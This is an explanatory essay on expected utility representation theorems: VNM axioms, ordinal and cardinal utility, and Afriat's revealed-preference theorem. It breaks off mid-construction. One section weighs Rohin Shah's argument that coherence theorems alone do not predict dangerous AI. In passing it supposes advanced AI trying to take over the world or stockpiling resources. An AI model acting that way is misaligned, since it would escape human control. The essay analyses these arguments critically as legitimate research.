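# What expected utility representation theorems establish about an agent

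## What a representation theorem is and how arguments use it

Expected utility theory is an account of choice under uncertainty. It assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome and ranks options by the probability-weighted average of these numbers. In this field, a representation theorem is a mathematical proof that an agent's preferences fit this description if they satisfy certain conditions, called axioms. The best known, the VNM theorem, comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Economists use these theorems to model consumers and investors, philosophers use them to argue about what rationality requires, and some writers on artificial intelligence use them to predict how advanced systems will behave. All of these arguments also need premises that the theorems don't supply, and those premises are usually the part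 worth disputing.

### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The walk has three possible outcomes: the walker stays dry with free hands, stays dry but has to carry an umbrella, or gets wet. An outcome is what an agent may end up with, described in as much detail as matters to the agent. If the walker also minds looking foolish with an umbrella in the sunshine, the example needs more than three outcomes.

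A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each. If the chance of rain is 60 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 0.6 probability of getting wet and a 0.4 probability of staying dry with nothing to carry. Taking the umbrella leads to the same outcome whatever the weather, and decision theorists count that as a lottery too, with a single outcome at probability 1.

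A preference relation compares an agent's options in pairs, using the basic relation "at least as preferred as". If A and B are each at least as preferred as the other, the agent is indifferent between them. If A is at least as preferred as B but not the reverse, the agent strictly prefers A. Some economists identify preference with choice, while most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, take it to be a judgement that explains choice.

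The preference relation also has to cover many options that nobody will ever offer. The VNM theorem assumes that the agent has preferences over every possible lottery over the outcomes (the same walk with a 3 per cent chance of rain, with a 3.1 per cent chance, and so on). Schmeidler and Wakker (1990), in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, describe this assumption as sometimes "heroic". Any record of an agent's actual choices covers far fewer options.

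Finally, a utility function is an assignment of numbers to outcomes that reproduces the agent's preferences under a stated rule. The rule here is expected utility. For a lottery L that yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on,

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

If we assign the number 10 to "dry and free", 5 to "dry but encumbered" and 0 to "wet", then taking the umbrella has expected utility 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. These numbers therefore fit a walker who prefers to take the umbrella, but not one who prefers to leave it.

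### The form of the theorem

A typical representation theorem has an existence part and a uniqueness part. According to the existence part of the VNM theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that, for any lotteries L and M, L is at least as preferred as M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). According to the uniqueness part, if two functions u and u′ both do this, then u′ = a·u + b for some numbers a > 0 and b. The axioms are conditions on the agent's comparisons, for instance that the agent's preferences do not form a cycle.

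One direction of the "if and only if" is easy to prove. Anyone who ranks lotteries by a weighted average of fixed numbers automatically satisfies the axioms, and Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, leaves that proof to the reader. The hard direction is to derive a scale of numbers from the axioms, which concern only which of two lotteries the agent prefers, not utilities or strengths of desire.

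The equivalence makes the theorem useful in an argument. One violation of any axiom shows that no utility function fits the agent's preferences. The equivalence also lets people who disagree about maximising expected utility debate the axioms instead, one at a time, which Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, counts as an important advantage of such theorems. However, Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities, rests on seven postulates, and Schmeidler and Wakker point out that two of them do not follow from expected utility maximisation. An agent could violate one of those two and still maximise expected utility, so with a theorem of this kind it matters which axiom the agent has violated.

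### Rankings and temperatures

The uniqueness part is easy to skip over, but it settles which features of the numbers mean anything.

Ordinal utilities represent only the order of the outcomes, much as Mohs's scale represents only the order of minerals by hardness. Talc scores 1 and topaz 8, which means only that topaz scratches talc and talc does not scratch topaz. Multiplying every score by five and adding seventeen, or raising 36 to the power of each score, would produce an equally good scale. Similarly, for someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the utilities 3, 2 and 1, and then 100, 0 and −8, as equally correct.

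A temperature scale carries more information, because ratios of differences are the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the same steps are 36 and 18 degrees. Ratios of the temperatures themselves depend on the scale. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it makes no sense to call the warmer day "twice as hot". Cardinal utility works the same way. Its ratios of differences are fixed, and only the zero and the unit can be chosen freely, as the formula u′ = a·u + b expresses.

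Expected utility requires cardinal utility. Suppose the walker's utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0. The order of the three outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella now has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. If utility were merely ordinal, both sets of numbers would be equally good, and the instruction to maximise their average would make no sense. Changing only the zero and the unit keeps the lotteries in the same order. Because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, replacing u by a·u + b, with a > 0, turns every expected utility EU into a·EU + b.

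### Describing, explaining and advising

People put a theorem of this form to three quite different uses, and an argument can slide from one to another without anyone noticing.

The least demanding use is description. An economist who wants to predict what people will buy needs a compact summary of their choices, and a utility function is one. Dekel and Lipman (2009), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, describe a man who insures his house and occasionally plays poker with his friends. A simple model, on which he cares only about money and is always averse to risk, may predict well whether he will insure his car and his boat, even though his poker playing contradicts it. Dekel and Lipman would keep the model because its purpose is not to predict whether he plays poker. They think the "story" attached to a model matters, because a plausible story gives some reason to trust the model's predictions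 about new cases, but the story need not be literally true.

If the utilities are to explain an agent's choices, they must also correspond to what the agent wants, and the probabilities, where the theorem supplies them, must correspond to what it believes. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey used preferences this way, to measure a person's beliefs and desires. But the mathematics does not guarantee the correspondence. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, remark that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, and that this does not make it one. They also imagine Sherlock Holmes after a blow to the head that gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences as they were. He now wants Irene Adler in danger but still prefers the actions that keep her safe. Because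 his preferences are unchanged, the theorem yields the same probabilities and utilities as before, even though they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

The objection that no mind's preferences could differ in this way from its beliefs and desires relies on a claim about psychology. That claim may be true, but whoever makes the argument has to defend it separately.

A popular way around the problem is to define utility in terms of preference, so that having a utility function just means having preferences with the right structure. Buchak calls this constructivism. It makes the correspondence automatic but leaves it unclear what the utilities explain. Some constructivists, the functionalists, answer that utility is a real psychological state defined partly by its role in preference. They may be right, but this is again a thesis in the philosophy of mind, which no theorem about preferences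 could prove.

The remaining use is to advise or criticise agents, on the grounds that a rational agent ought to maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Lyle Zynda, sets out the usual argument with three premises. The first is that the axioms are the axioms of rational preference. The second is that anyone whose preferences obey them can be represented as an expected utility maximiser. The third is that anyone who can be represented as one really is one. It follows that a person who fails to prefer acts with higher expected utility has violated an axiom of rational preference. Only the second premise is mathematical. The first is a claim about what agents ought to prefer, and the third is the same step from representation to reality that Holmes calls into question.

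### Why "maximise expected utility" is odd advice

Suppose an agent accepts all of this and tries to maximise expected utility. James Dreier, in his chapter of Mele and Rawling's *The Oxford Handbook of Rationality* (2004), imagines Liz, who can afford to apply to only one graduate programme, at Prestige U. or at Humble State. Each application is a lottery between admission and nothing. To compare their expected utilities, Liz needs utilities for the outcomes, and on the constructivist view these come from her preferences over lotteries, which include her preference between the two applications. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, the application she prefers already has the higher expected utility, because the utilities are assigned to fit that preference, so she need only choose what she prefers. If her preferences violate the axioms, no utility function represents them, and she has no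 expected utility to maximise. Dreier concludes that it is "very misleading, at the least" to describe decision theory's advice as the advice to maximise. If decision theory offers any advice, it is to bring one's preferences into line with the axioms.

Buchak makes the same point by distinguishing two readings of the norm. On the narrow reading, the agent has a utility function and ought to maximise its expectation. On the wide reading, the norm is "Be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximize". Only the wide reading is equivalent to obeying the axioms. The narrow reading makes sense only if an agent can have a utility function while failing to maximise its expectation, which requires utility to be more than a summary of preferences that satisfy the axioms.

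Dreier's remark applies most clearly to an agent that has already ranked everything, and few agents have. Schmeidler and Wakker describe a market vendor who must decide whether to order 50 portions of ice cream at $1 each, to sell at $2. In good weather he gains $50 and in bad weather he loses $50. He may have no settled preference about ordering, but he can estimate the probability p of good weather and his utilities for the three sums of money, and order if p·U($50) + (1 − p)·U(−$50) is greater than U($0). The calculation gives him a preference he lacked, but it needs his utilities as inputs. If he gets these from simpler choices that are easier to judge, the calculation extends his preferences about those choices to a harder case while keeping the whole set consistent with the axioms. This is close to what Dreier takes the advice to be.

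### Which comes first, utility or preference

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli would not have found the advice odd, since for him utility came first. Mathematicians before him valued a gamble at its expected payoff. His *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, published in Latin in 1738 and in English in 1954, begins with their rule, which multiplies each possible gain by the number of ways it can occur and divides the sum of these products by the total number of cases. His cousin Nicholas had devised a game that was a problem for this rule. In the modern version, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player receives 2ⁿ dollars if this happens on toss n. Each possible n adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 dollar to the expected payoff, so the sum is infinite, yet most people would sell their place in the game for very little.

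Fishburn distinguishes two parts of Bernoulli's solution. The first, which does not involve risk, is that the value of wealth to its owner grows as the logarithm of the amount, so each additional dollar adds less value than the one before. The second is that a gamble is worth the expectation of this value. If one applies the logarithm to the winnings alone, the game is worth $4.

Economists adopted the idea of diminishing value, but from the 1880s on, ordinalists such as Vilfredo Pareto held that utility represents only an order of preference. On that view, Bernoulli was averaging arbitrary numbers. Ramsey found a solution in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later found a simpler one. They started with the agent's preferences among lotteries, which the ordinalists had no reason to reject, and derived both the utilities and the expectation rule from axioms on those preferences. Their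 proof first appeared in 1947, in the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern use the same formula as Bernoulli, but their "utility" is a different quantity. Fishburn illustrates this with the sum of money whose utility lies halfway between those of $0 and $100. For Bernoulli, it is the sum x at which a person prefers $100 to x exactly as strongly as they prefer x to $0, which might be $40. For von Neumann and Morgenstern, it is the sum that the person finds exactly as good as a coin toss between $0 and $100. The axioms don't require these two sums to be equal. By Fishburn's account, economists took about a decade to understand the difference, and several of them wished that von Neumann and Morgenstern had chosen a different word.

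Since then, the standard approach has been to derive utility from preference, but there are alternatives. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* defends a version of expected utility theory that starts instead from dominance, which it treats as the most basic preference that rationality requires, and adds conditions for when an agent should be indifferent.

### Questions to put to an argument

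Anyone who has to judge an argument that cites a representation theorem can work through these in order:

1. Does the agent face any uncertainty? If it does not, what do the numbers carry beyond a ranking?
2. Which choices between lotteries fix the utilities, and which axioms does the construction need?
3. Do the resulting numbers measure how strongly the agent wants things, or its attitude to risk, or some mixture?
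4. Would a rule that treats attitude to risk separately describe the agent as well or better?
5. Where do the probabilities come from? If nobody supplies them, do the agent's preferences determine its beliefs as well as its utilities?
6. How finely does the argument describe outcomes, and could a finer description make any behaviour at all fit?
7. Does the agent in question, human or artificial, actually satisfy the axioms?
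8. If it does not, is that a fault, and what does the agent lose by it?
9. If it does, does anything follow about what goals it has, as people who argue from coherence to the behaviour of advanced AI suppose?

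## Choices without chance: what a ranking can and cannot tell

The usual statement of the VNM theorem has four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. An agent that always knows exactly what each of its options will lead to cannot violate the last two, because they concern mixtures of outcomes and the agent only compares sure outcomes. Independence says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. Continuity says, roughly, that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

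The remaining axioms are completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, of any two outcomes, at least one is at least as preferred as the other. Transitivity means that if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C. Many authors don't list these as axioms. The lecture notes *Revealed Preferences and Utility Functions* (2018), for instance, define a preference relation as a complete and transitive one. This is convenient in proofs, but makes it easy to forget that both conditions are assumptions about the agent.

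### The ordinal theorem

By the ordinal representation theorem, a preference relation on a finite set of outcomes is complete and transitive if and only if there is a utility function u such that x is at least as preferred as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y).

The proof gives each outcome a score equal to the number of outcomes, itself included, that it is at least as preferred as. If an agent likes A best, is indifferent between B and C, and likes D least, then A scores 4, B and C score 3 each, and D scores 1. In general, if x is at least as preferred as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as preferred as every outcome counted in y's score, so x scores at least as high. If x is not at least as preferred as y, then by completeness the agent strictly prefers y. In that case, y's score includes every outcome counted in x's score, and also y itself, so y scores higher. Conversely, any preferences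 that numerical scores represent must be complete and transitive, because the relation ≥ between numbers is.

The uniqueness part is much weaker than in the VNM theorem. A second function u′ represents the same preferences if and only if u′ = f(u) for some strictly increasing f. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) defines ordinal utility this way.

With infinitely many outcomes, a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function that represents it. For example, an agent might judge outcomes by safety and profit, each a real number from 0 to 1. It always prefers more safety, however small the difference, and considers profit only to break exact ties. Decision theorists call this order lexicographic, because dictionaries order words the same way. The order is complete and transitive, but Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that no utility function represents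 it.

No utility function can represent this order. Suppose a function u did. At each level of safety, an outcome with profit 1 is better than an outcome with profit 0, so u must leave a gap between the two. Gaps at different levels of safety cannot overlap, because every outcome at the higher level beats every outcome at the lower one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, and no two gaps share one. But there are uncountably many levels of safety and only countably many fractions, so u cannot exist. A ranking has a utility function exactly when there is a countable collection of outcomes such that, whenever the agent strictly prefers x to y, some member of the collection ranks no higher than x and no lower than y. This condition goes back to Garrett Birkhoff and Debreu.

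This hardly matters for actual agents. If safety and profit come in steps of a thousandth, there are about a million outcomes, and we can number them in order from worst to best. Economists usually exclude lexicographic orders by assuming a kind of continuity that concerns nearby options rather than gambles. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity conditions have no content for finite collections of options, so no finite list of comparisons could show that an agent violates one. The case is still relevant when somebody calls it incoherent to give one value absolute priority over another, because such a priority violates neither completeness nor transitivity when nothing is uncertain.

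### Two utility functions, one agent

Suppose an agent prefers a parcel to arrive today (A) rather than tomorrow (B), and tomorrow rather than never (C). One analyst describes this agent with the utilities (10, 9, 0) for A, B and C, and another with (10, 1, 0).

Choices between sure outcomes cannot settle which analyst is right. Both sets of numbers imply that the agent takes A over B, A over C and B over C, and that it takes A when all three are available, and these are the only menus to offer. A single choice involving a gamble could distinguish the two descriptions. The agent could be offered either B for certain or a lottery that gives A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p. The lottery has expected utility 10p on both descriptions. The first set of numbers implies that the agent gambles only if p is above 0.9, and the second implies that it gambles whenever p is above 0.1.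 The two analysts therefore make opposite predictions when p is between 0.1 and 0.9.

If the only evidence is a ranking of A, B and C, the two utility functions are equally good representations of the same ranking. The first seems to describe an agent who barely minds the delay, and the second an agent for whom a day's delay is nearly as bad as losing the parcel, but that difference comes only from the choice of numbers. A utility function fitted to choices between sure outcomes therefore can't show that an agent "barely minds" something.

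### A perfect predictor in a deterministic universe

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point to argue against the claim that the VNM theorem by itself gives us reason to expect very capable AI systems to be dangerous. He does not deny that they may be dangerous.

Shah argues by reductio. He says a good argument for AI risk should still apply if the universe is deterministic and if the AI is more intelligent, so it should also apply to an AI that can perfectly predict everything a deterministic universe will do. Such a system does not need probabilities, and the VNM theorem has almost no content for it. By Shah's account, only transitivity is left: if the system chooses A over B and B over C, it also chooses A over C. Nobody would infer from this that the system will try to take over the world, so if that inference is a good one, something other than the theorem must support it.

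Shah suggests thinking of the VNM theorem as a result about compression. One could describe how an agent chooses between every pair of N outcomes by listing all N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which takes 4,950 entries for 100 outcomes. If the choices are transitive, a ranking with 100 entries gives the same information. With lotteries, there are uncountably many options and no list of pairs could be complete, but according to the theorem 100 numbers are still enough, one for each outcome. (Shah sets aside the technicality that writing down a real number may take infinitely many digits.) The compression works equally well whatever the numbers are, and a utility function can assign any number to any outcome, independently of the others. People who draw stronger conclusions have usually added a condition, for instance that utility rises with the amount of money the agent has.

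The claim that only transitivity survives is slightly too strong, because completeness survives as well. Even someone with perfect foresight can have incomplete preferences. Suppose a person knows exactly how life as a lawyer and life as a musician would go, and prefers neither. A slightly higher salary would improve the lawyer's life, but the person might still not prefer it to the musician's. No utility function can represent this preferential gap, because it would have to give the musician's life the same number as the lawyer's life both with and without the raise, while giving the lawyer's life a higher number with the raise.

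Shah's setup hides this because it starts from a procedure that picks one outcome from every pair. An agent that always picks something automatically has complete preferences if preference is simply choice. But if preference is a judgement that explains choice, completeness is a substantive assumption, and the more doubtful of the two remaining assumptions. The distinction can also show up in behaviour. Someone with a preferential gap who picks arbitrarily might choose law over music, music over better-paid law, and better-paid law over law, which looks like a cycle.

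### Does it matter that real agents are uncertain?

An obvious reply to Shah is that no real agent predicts perfectly, so every action is to some degree a gamble and the independence axiom always has something to apply to. On this view, the deterministic universe has little bearing on real agents.

As a description of real agents this is right, and it restores a good deal of content. If a system satisfies all the axioms, its choices among a few gambles fix where B lies between A and C, and an observer can then predict its choices among gambles that nobody has offered it. But this content doesn't help the argument Shah attacks, because Independence only constrains how an agent's ranking of one lottery relates to its rankings of others, not which outcome it ranks highest. An agent that would rather lose the parcel than receive it can still maximise expected utility. Andrews, an economist who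 proposes using representation theorems to evaluate and train language models, says that coherence does not restrict which objective fits the behaviour, and that a model could satisfy every axiom with a terrible utility function.

The reductio is the weaker of the two arguments, because it assumes that the argument for AI risk, and not just its conclusion, should still hold in the limiting case. Someone could hold that uncertain systems are dangerous for one reason and perfect predictors for another. For example, the argument that a system will stockpile resources as insurance against surprises works only if surprises are possible. The safer argument is that the theorem leaves the utilities of outcomes free, with or without chance.

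Even without uncertainty, consistency can rule out some behaviour, provided one already knows what the agent cares about. *A simple toy coherence theorem* shows this for an agent that moves through a series of states in discrete steps. The current state and the agent's action together determine the next state, and only the final state has any value. Suppose a robot can walk between any two rooms in one step but always stays where it is. If only its location at noon matters, the kitchen must be at least as good as any other room, because a robot that starts there could have gone to any of them but stayed. The same reasoning applies to every other room, so all the rooms must be equally good. The robot's behaviour is therefore optimal only if it doesn't matter where it ends up. The theorem excludes exactly those policies whose inconsistent choices link all the final states in this way.

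The argument depends mostly on the stipulation about value. If the robot slightly dislikes walking, staying put makes sense. The post accepts this, and points out that with arbitrary rewards at earlier steps, any policy is optimal for some nontrivial values. (Utility functions over whole histories allow the most freedom of this kind.) It also accepts that the proof fails when the agent is unsure which state it is in, which is the more realistic case. Someone who assumes that an AI system cares only about some distant final state has already assumed most of what they needed to establish about its goals.

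### Shopping with a budget

Prices make riskless choices much more informative, because a shopper who buys one basket rejects every other basket they could have afforded. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat worked out exactly what a finite record of purchases can reveal. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys his theorem and the later results that build on it.

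Suppose that on Monday an apple costs $1 and a loaf of bread $2, and a shopper buys one apple and four loaves for $9. On Tuesday an apple costs $2 and a loaf $1, and she buys four apples and one loaf, again for $9. Tuesday's basket would have cost only $6 on Monday, so she could have bought it then and spent another $3 on food. If she prefers more to less, she must strictly prefer Monday's basket. But Monday's basket would have cost only $6 on Tuesday, so by the same reasoning she must strictly prefer Tuesday's. No utility function that increases with the quantities of both goods fits both purchases.

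Economists say one basket is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out cycles of revealed preference that contain a strict step. Anyone who maximises a strictly increasing utility function satisfies GARP. Conversely, Afriat proved that if a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, some strictly increasing utility function fits it.

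The proof constructs the function. Write xₜ for the basket bought on occasion t and pₜ·x for the cost of a basket x at that occasion's prices. GARP guarantees that there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for all occasions s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

The utility of any basket x is then the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

For example, if the shopper swaps her baskets, she buys four apples and one loaf on Monday and one apple and four loaves on Tuesday. On each day her basket costs $6 and the other would have cost $9, so her choices do not conflict. Setting u = 0 and λ = 1 for both days satisfies the inequalities. The utility of a basket of a apples and b loaves is then the smaller of a + 2b − 6 and 2a + b − 6. On Monday, the first expression is at most 0 for every basket she could buy for $6, and the basket she chose has a utility of exactly 0. The same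 holds on Tuesday with the second expression.

Setting Monday's u to 1 instead also satisfies the inequalities and produces another function that fits both purchases. The two baskets have equal utility under the first function, but Monday's has more under the second. As Andrews notes, the fitting utility function is not unique, and in this example we can't even tell from the record how she ranks the two baskets she bought. Afriat's function is also always concave, meaning that an extra unit of a good never adds more utility than the one before. This tells us nothing about the shopper, because any record that fits an increasing utility function also fits a concave one.

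The refutation based on the first pair of purchases assumed that the shopper prefers more to less. Afriat's theorem requires only a weaker assumption, local non-satiation, which means that for every basket there is another one close to it that she would prefer. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without any such restriction a constant utility function fits every possible record, because a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything. The assumption is harmless for groceries, but anyone who claims to have refuted or confirmed utility maximisation for a less familiar agent has to say what that agent is supposed to want more of, and why.

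### Cardinal utility without gambles

Cardinal utility does not require risk. The ordinal theorem treats outcomes as bare labels, but if outcomes have parts, or if the agent can compare more than outcomes, further axioms can also fix the ratios of utility differences.

One way to measure differences in value without gambles is to use trade-offs between attributes. Suppose a tenant is indifferent between a 40-minute commute at a rent of $800 and a 30-minute commute at $900, and also between 30 minutes at $800 and 20 minutes at $900. If the value of a flat is the sum of a value for its commute and a value for its rent, then cutting the commute from 40 minutes to 30 is worth as much to her as cutting it from 30 to 20, because each cut makes up for the same rise in rent, from $800 to $900. Repeating this builds a scale for commutes with equal steps.

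The crucial assumption is that the values she assigns to rent and commute can be added together. This requires her ranking of rents to be the same whatever the commute, and her ranking of commutes to be the same whatever the rent. With only two attributes, her trade-offs must also meet a further consistency condition, and the attributes must vary finely enough that a change in one can exactly compensate for a change in the other. The method fails for left and right shoes, because the value of another left shoe depends on how many right shoes one has.

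The agent can also compare differences directly, by judging whether the step from x to w is at least as large as the step from z to y. The representation then requires u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z) exactly when the agent judges that it is. In Fishburn's example of money, the agent judges the step from $0 to $40 equal to the step from $40 to $100, so the utility of $40 is the average of the utilities of $0 and $100. Further midpoints on either side of $40 fill in the scale. If the axioms are strong enough, they fix the utilities except for the choice of zero and unit.

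With a finite set of outcomes, this may not work unless the utilities are evenly spaced. In the parcel example, suppose the agent judges the step from C to B to be larger than the step from B to A. This rules out (10, 1, 0), but (10, 9, 0) and (10, 6, 0) both fit because they put all the differences in the same order. Narrowing the utilities further would require more outcomes to compare.

Economists who accepted only ordinal utility had a more basic objection. In 1935 R. G. D. Allen argued that no act of choice could express a comparison of differences, so the only evidence for one would be introspection or asking people. The philosopher Patrick Suppes disagreed, and in 1955 he and Muriel Winet proposed offering a housewife who owns a toaster and a waxer a choice between trading the toaster for a waffle iron and trading the waxer for a blender. If she picks the first trade, the step from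 toaster to waffle iron is at least as large for her as the step from waxer to blender. They also suggested asking how much she would pay for each replacement. Baccelli and Mongin note that the payment method assumes that she ranks amounts of money the same way whatever appliances she has, and that some amount of money always exactly compensates for a worse appliance. They think the trading method avoids these problems and cautiously defend it as a way to learn about differences in preference from choices. The trading method still seems to require that the appliances don't affect each other's value, since she owns a pair of them after either trade. In 1965 Suppes and Duncan Luce knew of no experiments that had tried either method.

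Suppes was also interested in measuring differences in utility by how reliably people choose. If someone picks w over x 90 per cent of the time and y over z only 60 per cent of the time, perhaps w and x differ more in utility than y and z do. Leonard Savage gave the counterexample of a boy who wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly favouring the pony, and between the pony and a better bicycle, slightly favouring the bicycle. But the boy takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If choice frequencies measured differences in utility, the very small differences between the pony and each bicycle would have to add up to a large difference between the bicycles.

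Sums over time are a third source of structure. Suppose the agent in the parcel example expects one parcel in each of two weeks, and the value of a two-week plan is the sum of the utilities of its weeks. Under the first plan, one parcel arrives on time and the other is lost. Under the second, both arrive a day late. With utilities (10, 9, 0), the first plan is worth 10 and the second 18. With (10, 1, 0), they are worth 10 and 2. The agent's choice between these two sure plans therefore distinguishes the two sets of utilities, which no choice between A, B and C could do.

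This requires the same utility function in each week, no interaction between weeks, and either no discounting of the future or discounting at a known rate. An agent that could manage with one late parcel but not with two would violate the second requirement. Martin Browning showed in 1989 what condition purchase records must meet to fit a consumer who maximises such a sum. Dziewulski and colleagues mention a later result that the same condition characterises consumers with quasilinear utility, for whom leftover money adds to the value of what they buy. So a record that meets the condition does not show that the consumer is adding up utilities over time.

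All of these utilities are cardinal only relative to a format. Baccelli and Mongin make this point using an agent's comparisons of differences. If the utilities 0, 1 and 2 represent these comparisons, then 1, 2 and 4 also represent them, as long as one compares ratios instead of differences. The middle outcome is halfway up the first scale and a third of the way up the second, and the agent's judgements give no reason to prefer either scale. The same is true of the VNM theorem, which fixes utilities only on the condition that a lottery's value is their expectation. None of these theorems guarantees that the utilities that fit an agent's two-week plans will also fit its gambles. Whether they do depends on the agent, and experimenters have tried to find out by measuring both.

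## Building a utility function from choices between lotteries

In the parcel example, the two analysts disagree about gambles such as a fair coin toss between A (arrival today) and C (no parcel at all). Given a choice between this toss and B (arrival tomorrow) for certain, an agent with utilities (10, 9, 0) takes B, and an agent with utilities (10, 1, 0) takes the toss.

A single answer doesn't determine an agent's utilities. An agent that takes B could also have the utilities (10, 6, 0), and we would have to offer it more gambles to find out. The VNM theorem gives the conditions under which all such questions lead to the same number for B.

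### The four axioms

The notation pL + (1 − p)N means the lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. The axioms apply to all lotteries L, M and N over the outcomes.

1. Completeness: L is at least as preferred as M, or M is at least as preferred as L. A patient violates this if she prefers neither an operation with a 2 per cent risk of death nor lifelong medication, and still prefers neither when the surgeon cuts the risk to 1.9 per cent, although she prefers the safer operation to the riskier one.
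2. Transitivity: if L is at least as preferred as M, and M as N, then L is at least as preferred as N. A buyer of raffle tickets violates this if he goes for the bigger prize whenever the chances are within five percentage points of each other, and for the better chance otherwise. He prefers a 30 per cent chance of $60 to a 34 per cent chance of $55, and that to a 38 per cent chance of $50, but he also prefers the $50 ticket to the $60 one.
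3. Independence: for any p above 0 and up to 1, L is at least as preferred as M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N is at least as preferred as pM + (1 − p)N. An agent violates this if it prefers B to the coin toss between A and C, but would rather have the toss once there is a 50 per cent chance that the parcel is lost whatever it chooses.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that it prefers pL + (1 − p)N to M, and M to qL + (1 − q)N. An agent violates this if it would like the parcel today rather than tomorrow, but will not accept any added risk of losing it, however small, to get it sooner.

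Schmeidler and Wakker call independence the most important innovation of the four. Fishburn uses Jensen's weaker 1967 version, which requires mixing to preserve only strict preferences. He then needs continuity to prove that mixing also preserves indifference.

The setup also assumes, separately from the axioms, that an agent cares only about the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A lottery is a list of outcomes with probabilities, so winning a prize if two fair coin tosses both land heads is the same lottery as winning it in a single draw with a one-in-four chance. Someone who cares about the difference does not have preferences over lotteries in this sense, so the theorem applies to them only if the outcomes are described in a way that includes the difference.

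The agent that refuses any added risk of loss ranks lotteries by the chance of losing the parcel, and looks at the chance of getting it today only to break ties. This is the same kind of ordering as the one that put safety before profit, applied to gambles, and it satisfies the three axioms other than continuity. Fishburn calls continuity more "a concession to our system of real numbers" than a demand of rationality, although he thinks there is some common sense in it. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that, with finitely many outcomes, the other three axioms still guarantee that the agent's preferences can be described by several utility functions in order of priority, where each one only breaks the ties that the earlier ones leave. An argument that assigns an agent a single utility function therefore needs continuity as well.

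### From indifference to numbers

The construction needs only finitely many outcomes. Suppose there is a fourth outcome D, arrival next week, and the agent ranks them A, B, D, C from best to worst.

Completeness and transitivity guarantee that a finite set of outcomes has a best member, A, and a worst member, C. Independence then guarantees that no lottery is better than A or worse than C. If we replace a lottery's prizes with A one at a time, each new prize is at least as good as the old one, so by independence the lottery never gets worse. We end with A for certain, which must therefore be at least as good as the original lottery. The same argument with C shows that no lottery is worse than C.

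The next step is to show that a higher chance of A, with C as the alternative, is always better. This requires the independence axiom, even though it looks obvious. For example, a lottery with a 45 per cent chance of A is the same as a three-quarters chance of playing a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of A and a one-quarter chance of C. The 60 per cent lottery is better than C, so by independence, replacing a quarter of it with C makes it worse. A gambler who prefers a 90 per cent chance of the parcel to the certainty of it, because he enjoys the suspense, violates independence.

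There is exactly one chance of A at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and B. The agent prefers the gamble when the chance is high and B when it is low, so a boundary separates the two ranges. Continuity guarantees that this boundary belongs to neither range. If the agent prefers the gamble at some chance p, continuity lets us raise the chance of C slightly without reversing the preference, so the agent also prefers the gamble at some chance below p. The high range therefore has no lowest member, and by a similar argument the low range has no highest one. At the boundary the agent prefers neither option, so by completeness it is indifferent. It can't be indifferent at two different chances, because it always prefers the gamble with the higher chance of A.

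Both other kinds of agent fail at this step. The agent that refuses any added risk prefers B to every gamble with some chance of C, and prefers A for certain to B, so no chance of A makes it indifferent between the gamble and B. An agent with a preferential gap might prefer the gamble when the chance of A is above 90 per cent and B when it is below 70 per cent, with no preference in between, so the procedure yields a range instead of a number.

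Suppose the agent is indifferent between B and a 90 per cent chance of A, and between D and a 40 per cent chance of A, where both lotteries give C otherwise. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, these chances are the utilities of B and D, so u(B) = 0.9 and u(D) = 0.4.

The last step handles lotteries with several prizes. Consider a 50 per cent chance of B, a 30 per cent chance of D and a 20 per cent chance of C. By independence, the agent doesn't mind if we replace B with the gamble that it finds exactly as good, and then do the same with D. Transitivity links the two replacements. What remains is a gamble between A and C alone, in which the total chance of A is

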